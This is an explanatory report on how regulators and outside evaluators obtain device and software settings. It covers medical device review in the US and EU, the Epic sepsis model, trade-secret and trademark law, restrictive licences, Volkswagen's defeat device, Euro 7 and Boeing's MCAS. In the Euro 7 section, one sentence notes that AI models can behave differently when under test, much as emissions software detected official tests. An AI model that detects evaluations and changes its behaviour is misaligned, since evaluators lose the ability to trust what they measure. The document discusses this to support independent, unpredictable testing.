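The European Union gives private reviewers a much larger role. Under Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the maker of a higher-risk device must satisfy a notified body. The notified body reviews class III devices most closely, assessing the technical documentation for every one, whereas for many lower-risk devices it examines only a sample.

Annex II of the regulation requires technical documentation covering the device's description and specifications, its design and manufacture, the analysis of benefits and risks, and test results. For software, the maker must describe how it designed and validated the program, including on the different hardware configurations that customers may use. Annex III adds the plan for monitoring the device after launch and the resulting reports. Like the American rules, the regulation doesn't list settings that every maker must state, but the notified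 body can demand further tests or evidence if the documentation doesn't explain how the device works. The notified body also audits the maker at its premises, sometimes without warning.

Article 109 of the EU Medical Device Regulation requires everyone involved in applying the regulation to protect trade secrets and other commercially confidential information "unless disclosure is in the public interest". The American rule on premarket approval files has no such exception for trade secrets. European authorities could cite the exception to justify releasing a setting after a safety scare, but it doesn't give researchers or doctors a right to receive it.

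For class III and implantable devices, Article 32 requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance. The maker writes it, the notified body checks it, and it then goes into Eudamed, the EU's device database. It must cover the clinical evidence, remaining risks, alternative treatments and how the device differs from earlier versions. Doctors could learn from the summary that a maker has changed a waveform, but the article doesn't require the maker to publish the new values.

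| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the riskiest devices | FDA staff | A notified body that the maker chooses and pays |
| Who writes the public summary | FDA, often working from the applicant's draft | The maker, with the notified body checking it |
| Can trade secrets be published? | Generally not from approval files | Only if disclosure is in the public interest |
| Must the public summary give all settings? | No | No |

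The FDA tells applicants that it can base its public summary on a well-prepared summary in the application, and it warns them against biased presentation and promotional claims.

### Predictive software in health records

Some medical software reaches patients without going through either route. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that not all clinical decision support software is a device under the agency's oversight. Hospitals often get predictive models from their electronic health records supplier. The best-known dispute over such a model concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

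Epic, a large American supplier of health record software, sold a model that scored hospital patients on their risk of sepsis. Hospitals began using it without a prior FDA review. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It therefore caught 843 cases, and about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

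The investigators also measured how well the scores separated patients who developed sepsis from those who did not. On the usual scale, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.63. Epic's documents had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Epic objected that the study did not allow for the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. Tuning the threshold could reduce false alarms only by increasing missed cases, or vice versa, and it would not change the score of 0.63.

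The team didn't need Epic's code to show that the model performed badly at one health system. Black-box access was enough because the team had the model's scores and knew what had happened to the patients. Explaining the poor performance would have taken more information about how Epic built the model. In October 2022 the news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, so the 2021 results don't describe the revised version. Epic changed how the model defined the onset of sepsis, made it less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before use. Relying on those orders was a problem because a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, in which case the alert comes too late to help.

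The US health department then required more disclosure through a rule known as HTI-1, finalised in December 2023. The rule applies to companies seeking federal certification for their health-record software. From the start of 2025, any such company that supplied a predictive model with its software had to give users 31 "source attributes", including the model's purpose, uses to avoid, the data used to train it, whether anyone had tested it on outside data, and how well it performed. Hospitals could use them to ask whether a sepsis model had been tested on patients like theirs.

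During the consultation, vendors objected that the rule could expose their trade secrets. The objection has some merit, since a rival could learn something about how to build a competing model from knowing which patients a model was trained on and how it performed on them. But the source attributes do not include the model's code or the weight it gives each input, and the rule requires the vendor to show the attributes to users of its software, not to the public. An independent researcher without access to a hospital's system might never see them.

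In December 2025 the department proposed a further rule, HTI-5, that would remove the source-attribute requirement as part of an effort to reduce the burden on software developers. It invited comments until the end of February 2026. The requirement remains in force unless the department adopts a final rule that removes it. If it were removed, hospitals could still ask for the same information in their contracts, but a small hospital has less bargaining power with a large vendor than a federal certification programme does.

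### What repairers can ask for

Independent repair companies also want information about settings. A company that restores a device to its original specifications is servicing it, but one that significantly changes the device's performance, safety specifications or intended use is remanufacturing it and takes on many of a manufacturer's legal duties. To avoid remanufacturing a device, a repairer needs to know the original specifications, which the maker may regard as secret.

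In June 2021 the FDA published draft guidance on how to distinguish servicing a medical device from remanufacturing it. BioWorld reported that two trade associations, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association and the Advanced Medical Technology Association, objected that the draft seemed to suggest makers must disclose trade secrets to outside repairers, which they said was clearly out of bounds.

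The associations had a reasonable concern about who would receive the information. The law requires the FDA to protect a maker's secrets, but a repairer has to protect them only if it signs a confidentiality agreement or some other law applies, and it may work for the maker's competitors. But a repairer doesn't need everything in the FDA's file. It could check a repaired pulse generator against a target voltage and an acceptable error without knowing why the maker chose that voltage or which alternatives it rejected. It would need more if it had to replace the software that creates the pulses.

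The FDA issued the final guidance in May 2024. FDA guidance is not legally binding, so it can't by itself force a maker to disclose a trade secret. If a maker refuses, a repairer has to rely on a contract, another law, or measurements of a working device.

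## Trade-secret and trademark arguments against disclosure

A maker that refuses to show its settings to a repairer or researcher usually calls them trade secrets. Trade-secret law protects a maker against its rivals, and often against publication, but gives it little basis for withholding settings from a regulator. A maker may also object to outsiders using its brand name, but trademark law has almost nothing to do with settings.

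### When a setting counts as a trade secret

California's trade-secret statute, which follows a model law that most American states have adopted, requires that the information have value because it is secret and that reasonable efforts be made to keep it secret. The EU Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 has a similar definition, which appears in the EU Court of Justice's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The directive protects information that people in the field don't generally know "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". That wording covers a pulse train made up of publicly known values.

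The holder has to prove that the information meets the definition of a trade secret. In April 2026, an American appeal court's ruling in a dispute over a cosmetic penile implant called Penuma showed how easily a holder can fail. FindLaw's *International Medical Devices, Inc. v. Robert Cornell* reproduces the opinion. James Elist, the urologist whose company makes Penuma, trained another urologist, Robert Cornell, in March 2018. Cornell signed a confidentiality agreement, watched several operations and heard Elist's ideas for improving the implant. He and two associates then filed patent applications, and a rival implant followed. A jury found that Cornell and others had misappropriated four trade secrets, and the trial judge awarded about $5.8 million in royalties and $11.5 million in exemplary (punitive) damages.

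The appeal court overturned both awards because none of the four items was a trade secret.

| Claimed secret | Why it was not secret |
|---|---|
| Pockets inside the silicone to soften it | A 1992 patent described internal cavities that did this |
| Mesh tabs near the tip, so that tissue grows into them | A 1980 patent described mesh patches there |
| Absorbable stitches used with the tabs | The 1980 patent described stitching the mesh, and experts on both sides agreed that surgeons knew absorbable stitches and generally preferred them |
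| A list of surgical instruments | The company emailed it to Cornell and to another business without marking it confidential |

Elist's side argued that nobody had ever built a product from the two old patents. The judges replied that a patent makes its contents generally known whether or not anyone uses them. The email to Cornell carried standard wording saying it "may contain" confidential information, but that did not help Elist's side either. The full court declined in July to reconsider the decision (Schliep, 2026, *Fed. Circ. Won't Review Reversal In $18M Penile Implant Case*).

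An evaluator faced with a secrecy claim should therefore first search the maker's patents and published papers, along with other people's old patents. This search won't always turn up the settings. The judges contrasted the Penuma ideas with the specifications in a 1965 case about a tape recorder. In that case, the general approach of using lighter parts and a faster motor control was public knowledge, but the exact specifications, which the maker had found by long trial and error, could still be secret. On that reasoning, a patent describing biphasic pulses for killing heart muscle would not end the secrecy of Medtronic's final Sphere-360 waveform.

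### The makers' case, and how far it goes

Monsanto, then a large American pesticide maker, made the economic argument for secrecy in court in the early 1980s. It was challenging a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publish the safety data that pesticide makers submitted and use one firm's data when judging a rival's product. The trial judge concluded that the law gave competitors "a free ride at Monsanto's expense". According to the U.S. Supreme Court, which decided *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* in 1984, developing a possible pesticide typically cost $5 million to $15 million a year for several years, and a firm might wait 14 to 22 years for any return. The average company tested 20,000 chemicals for each one it brought to market. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data alone.

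The same reasoning applies to device settings. A rival that read Medtronic's final Sphere-360 waveform in a journal could skip some of the work that led to it. The harm comes from rivals using the information, so the maker loses none of its lead if a regulator reads the settings and keeps them confidential.

Congress had also found a way to compensate pesticide makers without keeping their data completely secret. Under the 1978 version of the pesticide law, a firm had ten years of exclusive use of its data on a new active ingredient. For 15 years after other data were submitted, a later applicant could rely on them only if it offered to pay the original firm. Monsanto kept expanding its research and submitting data after the law took effect. This suggests that disclosure rules need not stop investment, although Monsanto is only one firm and still had a period of exclusive use. The scheme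 would be harder to run for device settings, because a regulator can see when an applicant cites another firm's data but not whether its engineers started from another firm's published waveform.

Competitors can benefit from learning only part of a trade secret. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, which reached the US Supreme Court in 2019, grocers explained why they kept each store's food-stamp sales confidential. Rival chains already estimate each other's sales to decide where to open stores, and real figures would make their models much more accurate. Similarly, a competitor that already knew a catheter's voltage could narrow its search considerably if it also learned the pulse width and spacing. Copying a catheter's waveform outright is harder because each waveform is specific to an electrode shape. Publication would still help rivals, and makers are right to count that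 as a harm.

Makers also worry about evaluators who change employers. An engineer who has seen a winning set of values can't forget it after joining a competitor, and the maker would struggle to prove that the engineer had used it. Makers fear a repeat of what happened with Cornell, who signed the confidentiality agreement in March 2018, before the first patent application followed in July. Elist lost because the ideas were already public, so the outcome doesn't reassure a maker whose settings really are secret.

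Rules can reduce this risk without removing it. Accredited American device reviewers can't have financial ties to device companies, and in European trade-secret litigation the duty of confidence continues after the case ends. A regulator could also make reviewers wait before taking a job with a competitor of a firm whose files they had read. Makers already face the same risk from their own engineers, who know more than any reviewer and also change jobs. But no rule can stop people from taking their general skills to a new job. In the tape-recorder case, the judges treated general engineering principles as part of an employee's "intellectual equipment", which a former employer can't claim.

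Another argument is that makers will volunteer less if they expect officials to publish what they receive. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, Gorsuch (2019) accepted for the Supreme Court's majority that private firms may need assurances about their information before they cooperate with federal programmes. This is a good argument where cooperation is optional. It is weaker for a high-risk medical device, because the maker can't sell it without filing an application, and omitting a material fact from that application is unlawful. It is somewhat stronger for information that the rules don't clearly require, such as the full record of rejected settings. AI companies can make the argument more strongly than device makers can, since they mostly decide for themselves which outside testers to let in.

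The makers' best argument against publication is that nobody can reverse it. The Supreme Court accepted in *Monsanto* that once others have the data, the holder loses its property interest in them, even if it can still use them. A court that later finds the release unlawful can award money but can't make the data secret again.

Courts deal with this by stopping the release until they have ruled. When two drug makers sued to stop the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, from publishing their files, a judge suspended the release while the cases ran (Outsourcing-Pharma, *EMA data transparency regulation upheld in ‘landmark rulings’*, 2018). The Supreme Court did the same for the grocers. These delays can last years, which matters if patients are being treated with the device in the meantime. The argument justifies giving the maker warning and time to go to court,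 but not keeping the settings from a regulator. When only a regulator sees them, the remaining danger is a leak or a bad redaction.

### American law on what officials may release

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a trade secret learned on official duty unless the law authorises the disclosure. Penalties include prison and dismissal. The Supreme Court has held that the ban also covers releases approved by the head of an agency, so an FDA commissioner would need legal authority to publish a trade-secret waveform, even if they thought the public should see it.

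The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to release records on request, subject to exemptions. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential "commercial or financial information" from persons outside the government, including companies. This exemption allows an agency to refuse a request, while the Trade Secrets Act can require it to refuse.

For decades, many courts followed a 1974 appeal ruling that information counted as "confidential" only if the agency showed that release would probably make it harder for the government to obtain information, or would substantially harm the firm's competitive position. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, relied on that test when it asked the Department of Agriculture for each store's food-stamp sales from 2005 to 2010. The trial judge found that release could do the grocers some competitive harm but not substantial harm, and ordered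 the department to hand over the figures.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2019. Gorsuch reasoned that Congress had not defined "confidential" when it passed the Act in 1966, so the word kept its ordinary meaning of private or secret. Information qualifies if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The first condition is always required. The majority did not decide whether the second is, because the grocers had received such an assurance.

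SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* reports a 6–3 vote, with Justice Breyer writing a partial dissent. The dissenters would have required the government to show that release would cause some harm. Gorsuch answered that the statute contains no such requirement and that the dissenters were making a policy argument for broad disclosure.

The ruling makes it harder to obtain device settings through a records request. Before 2019 a requester could argue that an old waveform no longer had much competitive value. Now the main question is whether the maker customarily keeps it private, even if nobody sells the device. The same reading later helped the US aviation regulator withhold Boeing's 737 MAX files from a passengers' group. But Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act govern only what happens to information after a maker submits it, not what a regulator may ask for.

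### *Monsanto* and the date of filing

Congress can change the rules on release, and *Monsanto* remains the main guide to what the government would owe the makers if it did. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair payment. The Supreme Court held in *Monsanto* that a trade secret recognised by state law is property for this purpose. It then considered whether Monsanto could reasonably have expected secrecy when it invested and filed its data, and found that this depended on the filing date.

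| When Monsanto filed | What the pesticide law provided at the time | Would publishing the data, or using them for a rival's application, be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Protected formulas, but was silent on health and safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Let firms mark trade secrets, which the EPA could not publish or use for a rival | Possibly |
| From 1 October 1978 | Allowed publication of health and safety data, and use for rivals on set terms | No |

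For its pre-1972 data, Monsanto relied on the Trade Secrets Act. The Court held that the Act punishes only unauthorised disclosure, so it did not guarantee that Congress would never authorise disclosure. The Court added that Monsanto should have anticipated that Congress might do so, because the industry had long been a source of public concern. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed and would have treated publishing the pre-1972 data as a taking too.

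Between 1972 and 1978 the government made an explicit promise, and Monsanto invested relying on it. Monsanto would still be entitled to payment only if the data were trade secrets under Missouri law, Monsanto had marked them as such when it filed, the EPA's use broke the promise in the statute, and the arbitration that the law provided for gave Monsanto less than the market value it had lost.

From October 1978, Monsanto knew the terms on which it was submitting data. The justices held that when a firm voluntarily submits data in return for the right to sell a pesticide, it can hardly call the agreed use of those data a taking, as long as the conditions are rationally related to a legitimate government interest. They cited a 1919 ruling that a manufacturer's right to keep its compounds secret is subject to the state's power to require a fair description of the product.

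The Supreme Court also held that the trial judge was wrong to block the EPA from enforcing the law, because a firm can sue for money after the government takes its property. Under *Monsanto*, a maker may be able to get compensation if the government publishes its secret, but it can't use the Fifth Amendment to block publication.

If Congress ordered the FDA to publish the pulse settings in every future application for an ablation catheter, makers would have a weak claim for compensation, since they would know the terms before filing. They would have a stronger claim if the FDA published settings already in its files, because it has assured them by regulation that it will remove trade secrets before releasing anything. Their position would be closer to Monsanto's between 1972 and 1978, although their assurance comes mainly from a regulation rather than a detailed statutory scheme.

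Later courts have been less favorable to governments. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients and allowed the state to publish them. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned raisins, the Supreme Court described *Monsanto* as a case about disclosing the hazards of dangerous products. Pulses that destroy heart muscle probably fit that description, but a hearing aid's gain table is a harder case.

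The pesticide law also distinguished between kinds of information, as a law on device settings would have to. The EPA could release health, safety and environmental data even if they revealed trade secrets, but it had to withhold manufacturing and quality-control processes and some details of inert ingredients unless release was necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk. The voltage and width of a pulse act directly on the patient, so they seem closer to safety data. A factory's method for calibrating its generators belongs with the manufacturing processes.

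### European law on who weighs the secret

The EU directive on trade secrets does not exempt firms from disclosure required by regulators. Article 1 preserves European and national rules that require trade-secret holders to disclose them, for reasons of public interest, to the public or to administrative and judicial authorities. It also preserves rules under which public bodies may release information that firms have given them. What a manufacturer must submit and what officials may publish depend on other laws, such as the Medical Device Regulation, which has a public-interest exception to confidentiality.

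EU law favours publishing information about medicines much more than American law does. Regulation 1049/2001 gives the public a right of access to documents held by EU institutions and agencies, with exceptions that include harm to commercial interests. The European Medicines Agency decided to release toxicology reports and a clinical study report that drug makers had submitted to get approval to sell two products, and the makers sued. The Court of Justice of the EU dismissed their final appeals in January 2020.

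PTC Therapeutics argued that the clinical study report for its medicine Translarna should be presumed confidential. The CJEU refused to presume this, against the advice of Advocate General Gerard Hogan (Bore, 2020, *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents lodged*). A drug maker now has to identify the passages it wants removed and explain how releasing each one would damage its commercial interests. An American maker need only show that it keeps the information private and has an assurance of privacy.

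Critics think the court made things too easy for competitors. *Third-party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency*, from the European policy think tank cep, objects that the judges acknowledged the risk that others will misuse released data but did not adequately address it. This is the free-ride argument again, and it is stronger here than against confidential submission because anyone, including a rival, can make the request.

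The 2020 rulings help much less with ablation catheters, because private notified bodies hold most European device files and Regulation 1049/2001 covers only documents held by EU institutions and agencies. A researcher could obtain a drug's clinical report from the EMA but have no equivalent way to obtain a catheter's pulse settings.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone operator refused a woman, whom the court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. European data-protection law entitles people subject to such decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved, and CK wanted to know how she had been assessed. Dun & Bradstreet told her that her score gave equal weight to certain social and demographic data, and claimed that a trade secret excused it from saying more.

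The expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the company should reveal the personal data it had used, the formula, the value it had assigned to CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different people would receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores calculated under the same rule for the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check its answer.

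The CJEU gave the formula less weight than the expert had in deciding what an explanation to the person affected requires. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The company might, for example, tell her how a change in her data would have changed the result. An algorithm alone would not be a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

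The judges also ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the "allegedly protected information" to the supervisory authority or court, according to the judgment as quoted by datenschutz notizen, a data-protection blog. The authority or court then weighs the competing rights and interests to decide whether the company may withhold the information. Austria could not keep a general rule that trade secrets override a person's right of access.

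The ruling rests on data-protection law, so it gives researchers no right to see a catheter's waveform. But its procedure could be used elsewhere. A maker that claimed secrecy would have to show the settings to an official, who could test the claim and would decide how much an outside evaluator or the public should see. A maker has little reason to object unless it doubts the official's judgment or ability to keep the settings secure.

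### What a trademark protects

Trademark law stops competitors from selling their own catheters as "Farapulse", the name of Boston Scientific's ablation system, but it doesn't give the company any rights over the voltage the system uses.

American trademark law doesn't protect functional features, even visible ones. In *TrafFix Devices v. Marketing Displays* (2001), a company had held patents on a pair of springs that kept temporary road signs upright in the wind. After the patents expired, a competitor copied the springs, and the company argued that buyers recognised its signs by them. The Supreme Court ruled that a feature is functional, and so can't be protected, if it is essential to the product's use or purpose or affects its cost or quality. A pulse setting that determines how much tissue dies clearly meets that test. A value that buyers never see also can't tell them who made the product.

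In the Penuma dispute, Elist's company lost its claims to all four trade secrets but kept $1 million in damages for the use of its trademark. Cornell and his practice had advertised the Penuma implant on a website, although the company had not authorised him to provide it. The appeal judges upheld the jury's finding that the advertising counted as offering a product under a counterfeit mark. Using the name to attract patients, as Cornell did, is different from using it to identify the implant tested in a study.

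An evaluator can generally name the product it tested without infringing a trademark. An infringement claim normally requires confusion about who makes the product, and readers of a study of the Farapulse catheter won't think that its investigators make it. American law on famous marks also exempts criticism and comment, and EU law allows people to use a mark to refer to its owner's goods. There is no well-known case in which a maker has used a trademark to withhold settings from an evaluator or to stop an independent test. Firms that have tried to suppress test results have relied mainly on contracts, trade secrets and claims that the results were false.

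A brand owner still has a fair complaint if an evaluator tests an altered or outdated unit and publishes the result under the brand. In 2017 the security company CrowdStrike sued the testing firm NSS Labs to stop it from publishing results for CrowdStrike's Falcon software, but the judge refused to block publication. When the firms settled in 2019, NSS Labs withdrew the results and acknowledged that it had tested Falcon without properly switching on its prevention features. That acknowledgment came from a settlement, not a court finding, but if it was accurate, readers had learned very little about Falcon as customers were meant to run it.

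This complaint supports disclosure more than secrecy. The name Sphere-360 covered three waveforms with different results, and Epic overhauled its sepsis model after the 2021 study. Readers can't tell from a name alone what an evaluator tested. They need the version, the date and the settings, or at least an identifier that the maker can match to them. An evaluator can avoid testing an outdated unit only if the maker says which configuration is current.

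### Contracts that forbid publishing results

Some makers restrict evaluators through the contract of sale or the software licence. A typical clause forbids customers from publishing performance test results without the maker's consent. Software engineers call it a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In the early 1980s, he and his colleagues published speed comparisons of database programs in which Oracle's did badly, and Oracle later added such a clause to its licence.

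Trade-secret law protects information that the maker has kept private, but these clauses also cover test results that the customer has produced. They can stop a customer who knows nothing about the settings from saying that the product was slow. They don't bind a tester who has never accepted the licence, though, because a contract binds only its parties.

In August 2018 Intel released new microcode, the low-level instructions that control a processor, to fix a security flaw. Users wanted to know how much the fix would slow their machines, but the licence forbade them to publish benchmarks or comparisons. After public criticism, Intel replaced the licence within days. Had the ban held, customers would have had to rely on Intel's own account of how the new configuration affected performance.

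Makers defend such clauses by arguing that amateur tests use poor settings and mislead buyers, as NSS Labs acknowledged its own test had done. But a clause that requires the maker's consent lets the maker block an accurate unfavourable test as easily as a careless one. A narrower clause could address this concern by requiring testers to state the version and settings they used and to give the maker time to reply before they publish.

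American law limits these clauses in some cases. In 2003, a New York court ordered the software company Network Associates to stop using wording that barred customers from publishing reviews. The court found the wording deceptive because it implied that some law forbade the reviews, so the ruling did not outlaw such bans in general. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids any term in a standard-form contract that stops individuals from publishing reviews, including performance assessments. It doesn't override terms that protect trade secrets, and it gives little protection to a hospital or laboratory that negotiates its own contract.

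Congress gave users of health-record software wider protection in the same year. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, a company seeking federal certification for such software generally may not restrict its customers from discussing the software's usability, its security or their experience with it, whereas catheter makers face no equivalent condition.

A confidentiality clause can't stop a customer from answering a regulator that has legal power to demand the information. A confidentiality agreement may also cover less than the maker hopes. Cornell's agreement excluded anything generally available to the public, so the claim for breach of contract failed once the judges found that the four claimed secrets didn't qualify for protection.

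## Declaring hidden software functions in cars and aircraft

A regulator can test a product, or it can require the manufacturer to list the software's functions and explain the reasons for them. Car regulators have required such lists for decades, and the US Congress imposed a similar duty on makers of large airliners in 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In each industry, a manufacturer had kept regulators from learning about an important software function. The two cases show what lists and tests can each detect.

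### What American car makers must list

An engine's computer constantly adjusts the emission controls. For example, a diesel engine may recirculate less exhaust gas when it is cold, because the gas can leave deposits that damage parts. American rules call any feature that makes such adjustments an auxiliary emission control device. *Appendix B*, from the California Air Resources Board (CARB), defines it as any element of design that senses temperature, speed, gear or another parameter in order to activate, adjust, delay or switch off emission controls. A few lines of software can meet this definition, and most such devices are legal.

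A defeat device is an auxiliary emission control device that makes the emission controls less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* for heavy-duty vehicles make exceptions, including for conditions that the official test substantially covers and for devices needed to protect the vehicle. The rules for cars follow the same pattern. Whether software is legal therefore depends partly on its purpose, which nobody can determine by measuring the exhaust.

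Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a car maker applying for approval had to list every auxiliary emission control device, state which parameters each one senses and controls, and justify each one. Any device that weakened the emission controls needed a detailed justification and the reasons it was not a defeat device. These rules cover the software function by function, whereas the FDA's rules for medical devices don't mention settings by name.

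The EPA doesn't have to accept the maker's reasons. An older rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) let it reject a justification based on the technology available and then refuse approval, so a maker could not rely on the limits of its own hardware if better hardware was on the market. The EPA can also investigate a suspect design, and the maker must then show that its software does not unnecessarily reduce emission control, according to a copy of the current rule from Counsel Stack.

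### Volkswagen

In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars on American roads with portable analysers attached to the exhaust. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, and published their results in May 2014. They focused mainly on nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. The limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams per mile.

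A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW X5, generally stayed at or below the limit. When the team put the two Volkswagens through the official test cycles in a California laboratory, both met the limit.

The engineers had found emissions far above the limit without seeing any code, but they could not tell whether a faulty part, poor calibration or deliberate design was the cause, and they did not accuse Volkswagen of cheating. Volkswagen told regulators that the cause was technical problems and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it began recalling cars for a software update meant to fix the problem. CARB tested updated cars in 2015 and found that they still exceeded the limit on the road. Volkswagen admitted cheating in September 2015, sixteen months after the study came out, and only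 after the EPA and CARB had made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an adequate explanation.

According to the EPA's notice of violation, the software used steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure to recognise the official test, and it ran the emission controls fully only then. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. The notice covered about 482,000 cars sold in the United States, and Volkswagen said that about 11 million vehicles worldwide had the software. Volkswagen had not declared the function in its applications.

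Contag, Li and colleagues later examined about 900 versions of engine firmware for *How They Did It* (2017) and found a potential defeat device in more than 400, spanning eight years. They identified the exact conditions the software used to detect a test. More road testing by the West Virginia team could not have revealed these conditions.

### Is testing the product enough?

A carmaker could argue that regulators should measure exhaust emissions and not examine the software. The Volkswagen case partly supports this view. The company's declaration was false and the road test was accurate, so a regulator that relied only on declarations would have missed the deception. A road test also requires no trust in the carmaker and reveals no trade secrets.

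But Volkswagen's cars had passed the official test for years. The West Virginia team found the excess emissions because it ran a test that the software did not recognise. Even then, regulators spent more than a year on Volkswagen's explanations and a recall that didn't work, because they knew how large the excess was but not what caused it. They also had no quick way to tell which other models had the same problem.

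Declaration rules can help even when a manufacturer lies, because omitting a function is itself a violation. In January 2017 the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of failing to disclose at least eight software functions in about 104,000 diesel pickups and sport utility vehicles. The agency had not yet decided whether any of the functions was a defeat device, but it could act on the omission while it investigated. Fiat Chrysler denied setting out to cheat, and it settled in 2019.

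Output tests are also more likely to detect a problem that occurs often. The Volkswagens exceeded the limit on practically every road trip, so testing a few cars on a few routes was enough to reveal the problem. A function that goes wrong only after a rare fault could pass thousands of ordinary tests.

### Europe's two documentation packages

European rules have required car makers to declare similar software since 2016. They distinguish a base emission strategy, which normally runs, from an auxiliary emission strategy, which replaces or modifies it for a specific purpose while certain conditions last. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1706* (2025) contains the version of these rules for Euro 7, the EU's next emission standard. Euro 7 applies to new types of car from 29 November 2026 and to all new cars a year later, with more time for small manufacturers.

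A maker can justify an auxiliary strategy on four grounds: the vehicle needs it to operate safely, it prevents sudden and irreparable damage to the engine or transmission, it runs only while the engine starts, or the emission control system has physical limits. The approval authority also has to check what switches the strategy on. For example, if a car cut its emission controls just below the lowest temperature in the official test, the authority could approve this only if the threshold came from the hardware's technical characteristics.

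The maker documents its strategies in two packages.

| | Extended package | Formal package |
|---|---|---|
| What it contains | Evidence for each strategy, the precise conditions that start and stop it, its effect on emissions, and the software versions | A description and justification of each strategy, the parameters that activate it, the expected increase in emissions, and how often it is likely to run |
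| Who keeps it | The approval authority, for at least ten years, or the maker if the authority allows it | The maker |
| Who can read it | The approval authority | Approval authorities, official test laboratories, market surveillance authorities, the Commission and recognised third parties, on request |

The extended package is "strictly confidential" and is limited to 100 pages, excluding annexes. If the maker keeps the package, the authority first reviews, identifies and dates it, and can inspect it for as long as the approval is valid. The maker has to add checksums, short codes calculated from the software that change if it changes, so that the authority can recognise the declared version.

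Euro 7 also addresses the problem that the West Virginia engineers faced by requiring the car to signal through its diagnostic port when a documented auxiliary strategy is running. A tester who measures high emissions can read the signal and look up the strategy in the formal package. If the signal is off, the maker is left to explain the high emissions. A dishonest maker could leave a strategy out of both packages, but emissions would then rise on the road with no declared reason.

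A maker may still omit a strategy from the extended package if it doesn't push emissions over the limit, if it doesn't make the controls less effective, or if the official test substantially covers the conditions that trigger it. The maker is the first to judge whether one of these exceptions applies. The regulation states that approval of the package does not prove that the car has no manipulation software. Market surveillance authorities may therefore run their own screening tests, and they keep the set of test conditions open so that makers can't predict it. AI models can also behave differently under test, so their evaluators have reason to run their own tests under unpredictable conditions too.

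Secrecy has been the most disputed part of the European system. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 582/2011* (2011), on trucks, already had two packages and kept the extended one confidential. In 2018 the Commission removed the confidentiality clause from the car rules. Some member states objected that competitors might obtain proprietary information and that national authorities might reach different decisions. The Commission responded in its *Note on Access to Information on Emissions*. ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, published the note and dates it to 2018 in *European Commission legal analysis on the obligation to disclose to the public* (2020).

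The Commission reasoned that automatically refusing every request could breach the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information, so authorities should weigh each request separately. But it also concluded that they could refuse. EU law does not let authorities withhold information on emissions into the environment on grounds of commercial confidentiality, but in the Commission's view the extended package describes how the controls work and not what cars release. That view is hard to accept for the whole package, since the maker also has to estimate how much each strategy changes the emissions.

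The Euro 7 text of 2025 makes the extended package strictly confidential again and now allows an authority to leave it with the manufacturer. It doesn't explain how this fits with the Commission's concern in 2018 about automatic refusals. Independent testers gain more than they lose, because the formal package lists the parameters that trigger each strategy. But members of the public who are not recognised third parties have no right to the formal package under the regulation.

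### How MCAS grew

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wings. This made the plane more likely to stall in some conditions, particularly in a high-speed "wind-up turn", which keeps tightening. According to the appeal judge Tatel (2023), in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. v. FAA*, Boeing wrote the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this tendency. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without a command from the pilots.

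In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, and only when sensors showed both a steep angle to the oncoming air and a high load on the wings. In 2016 Boeing's test pilots found that the plane also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees, and dropped the load condition, so a reading from a single angle sensor could now trigger it.

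The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that flight-test staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the United States, knew of the change. Key certification engineers and the staff who decide how much training pilots need told the inspector general that they had not known. A 2019 review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that Boeing had never presented MCAS to the FAA as a complete, integrated function, and that information about it was scattered across the certification documents.

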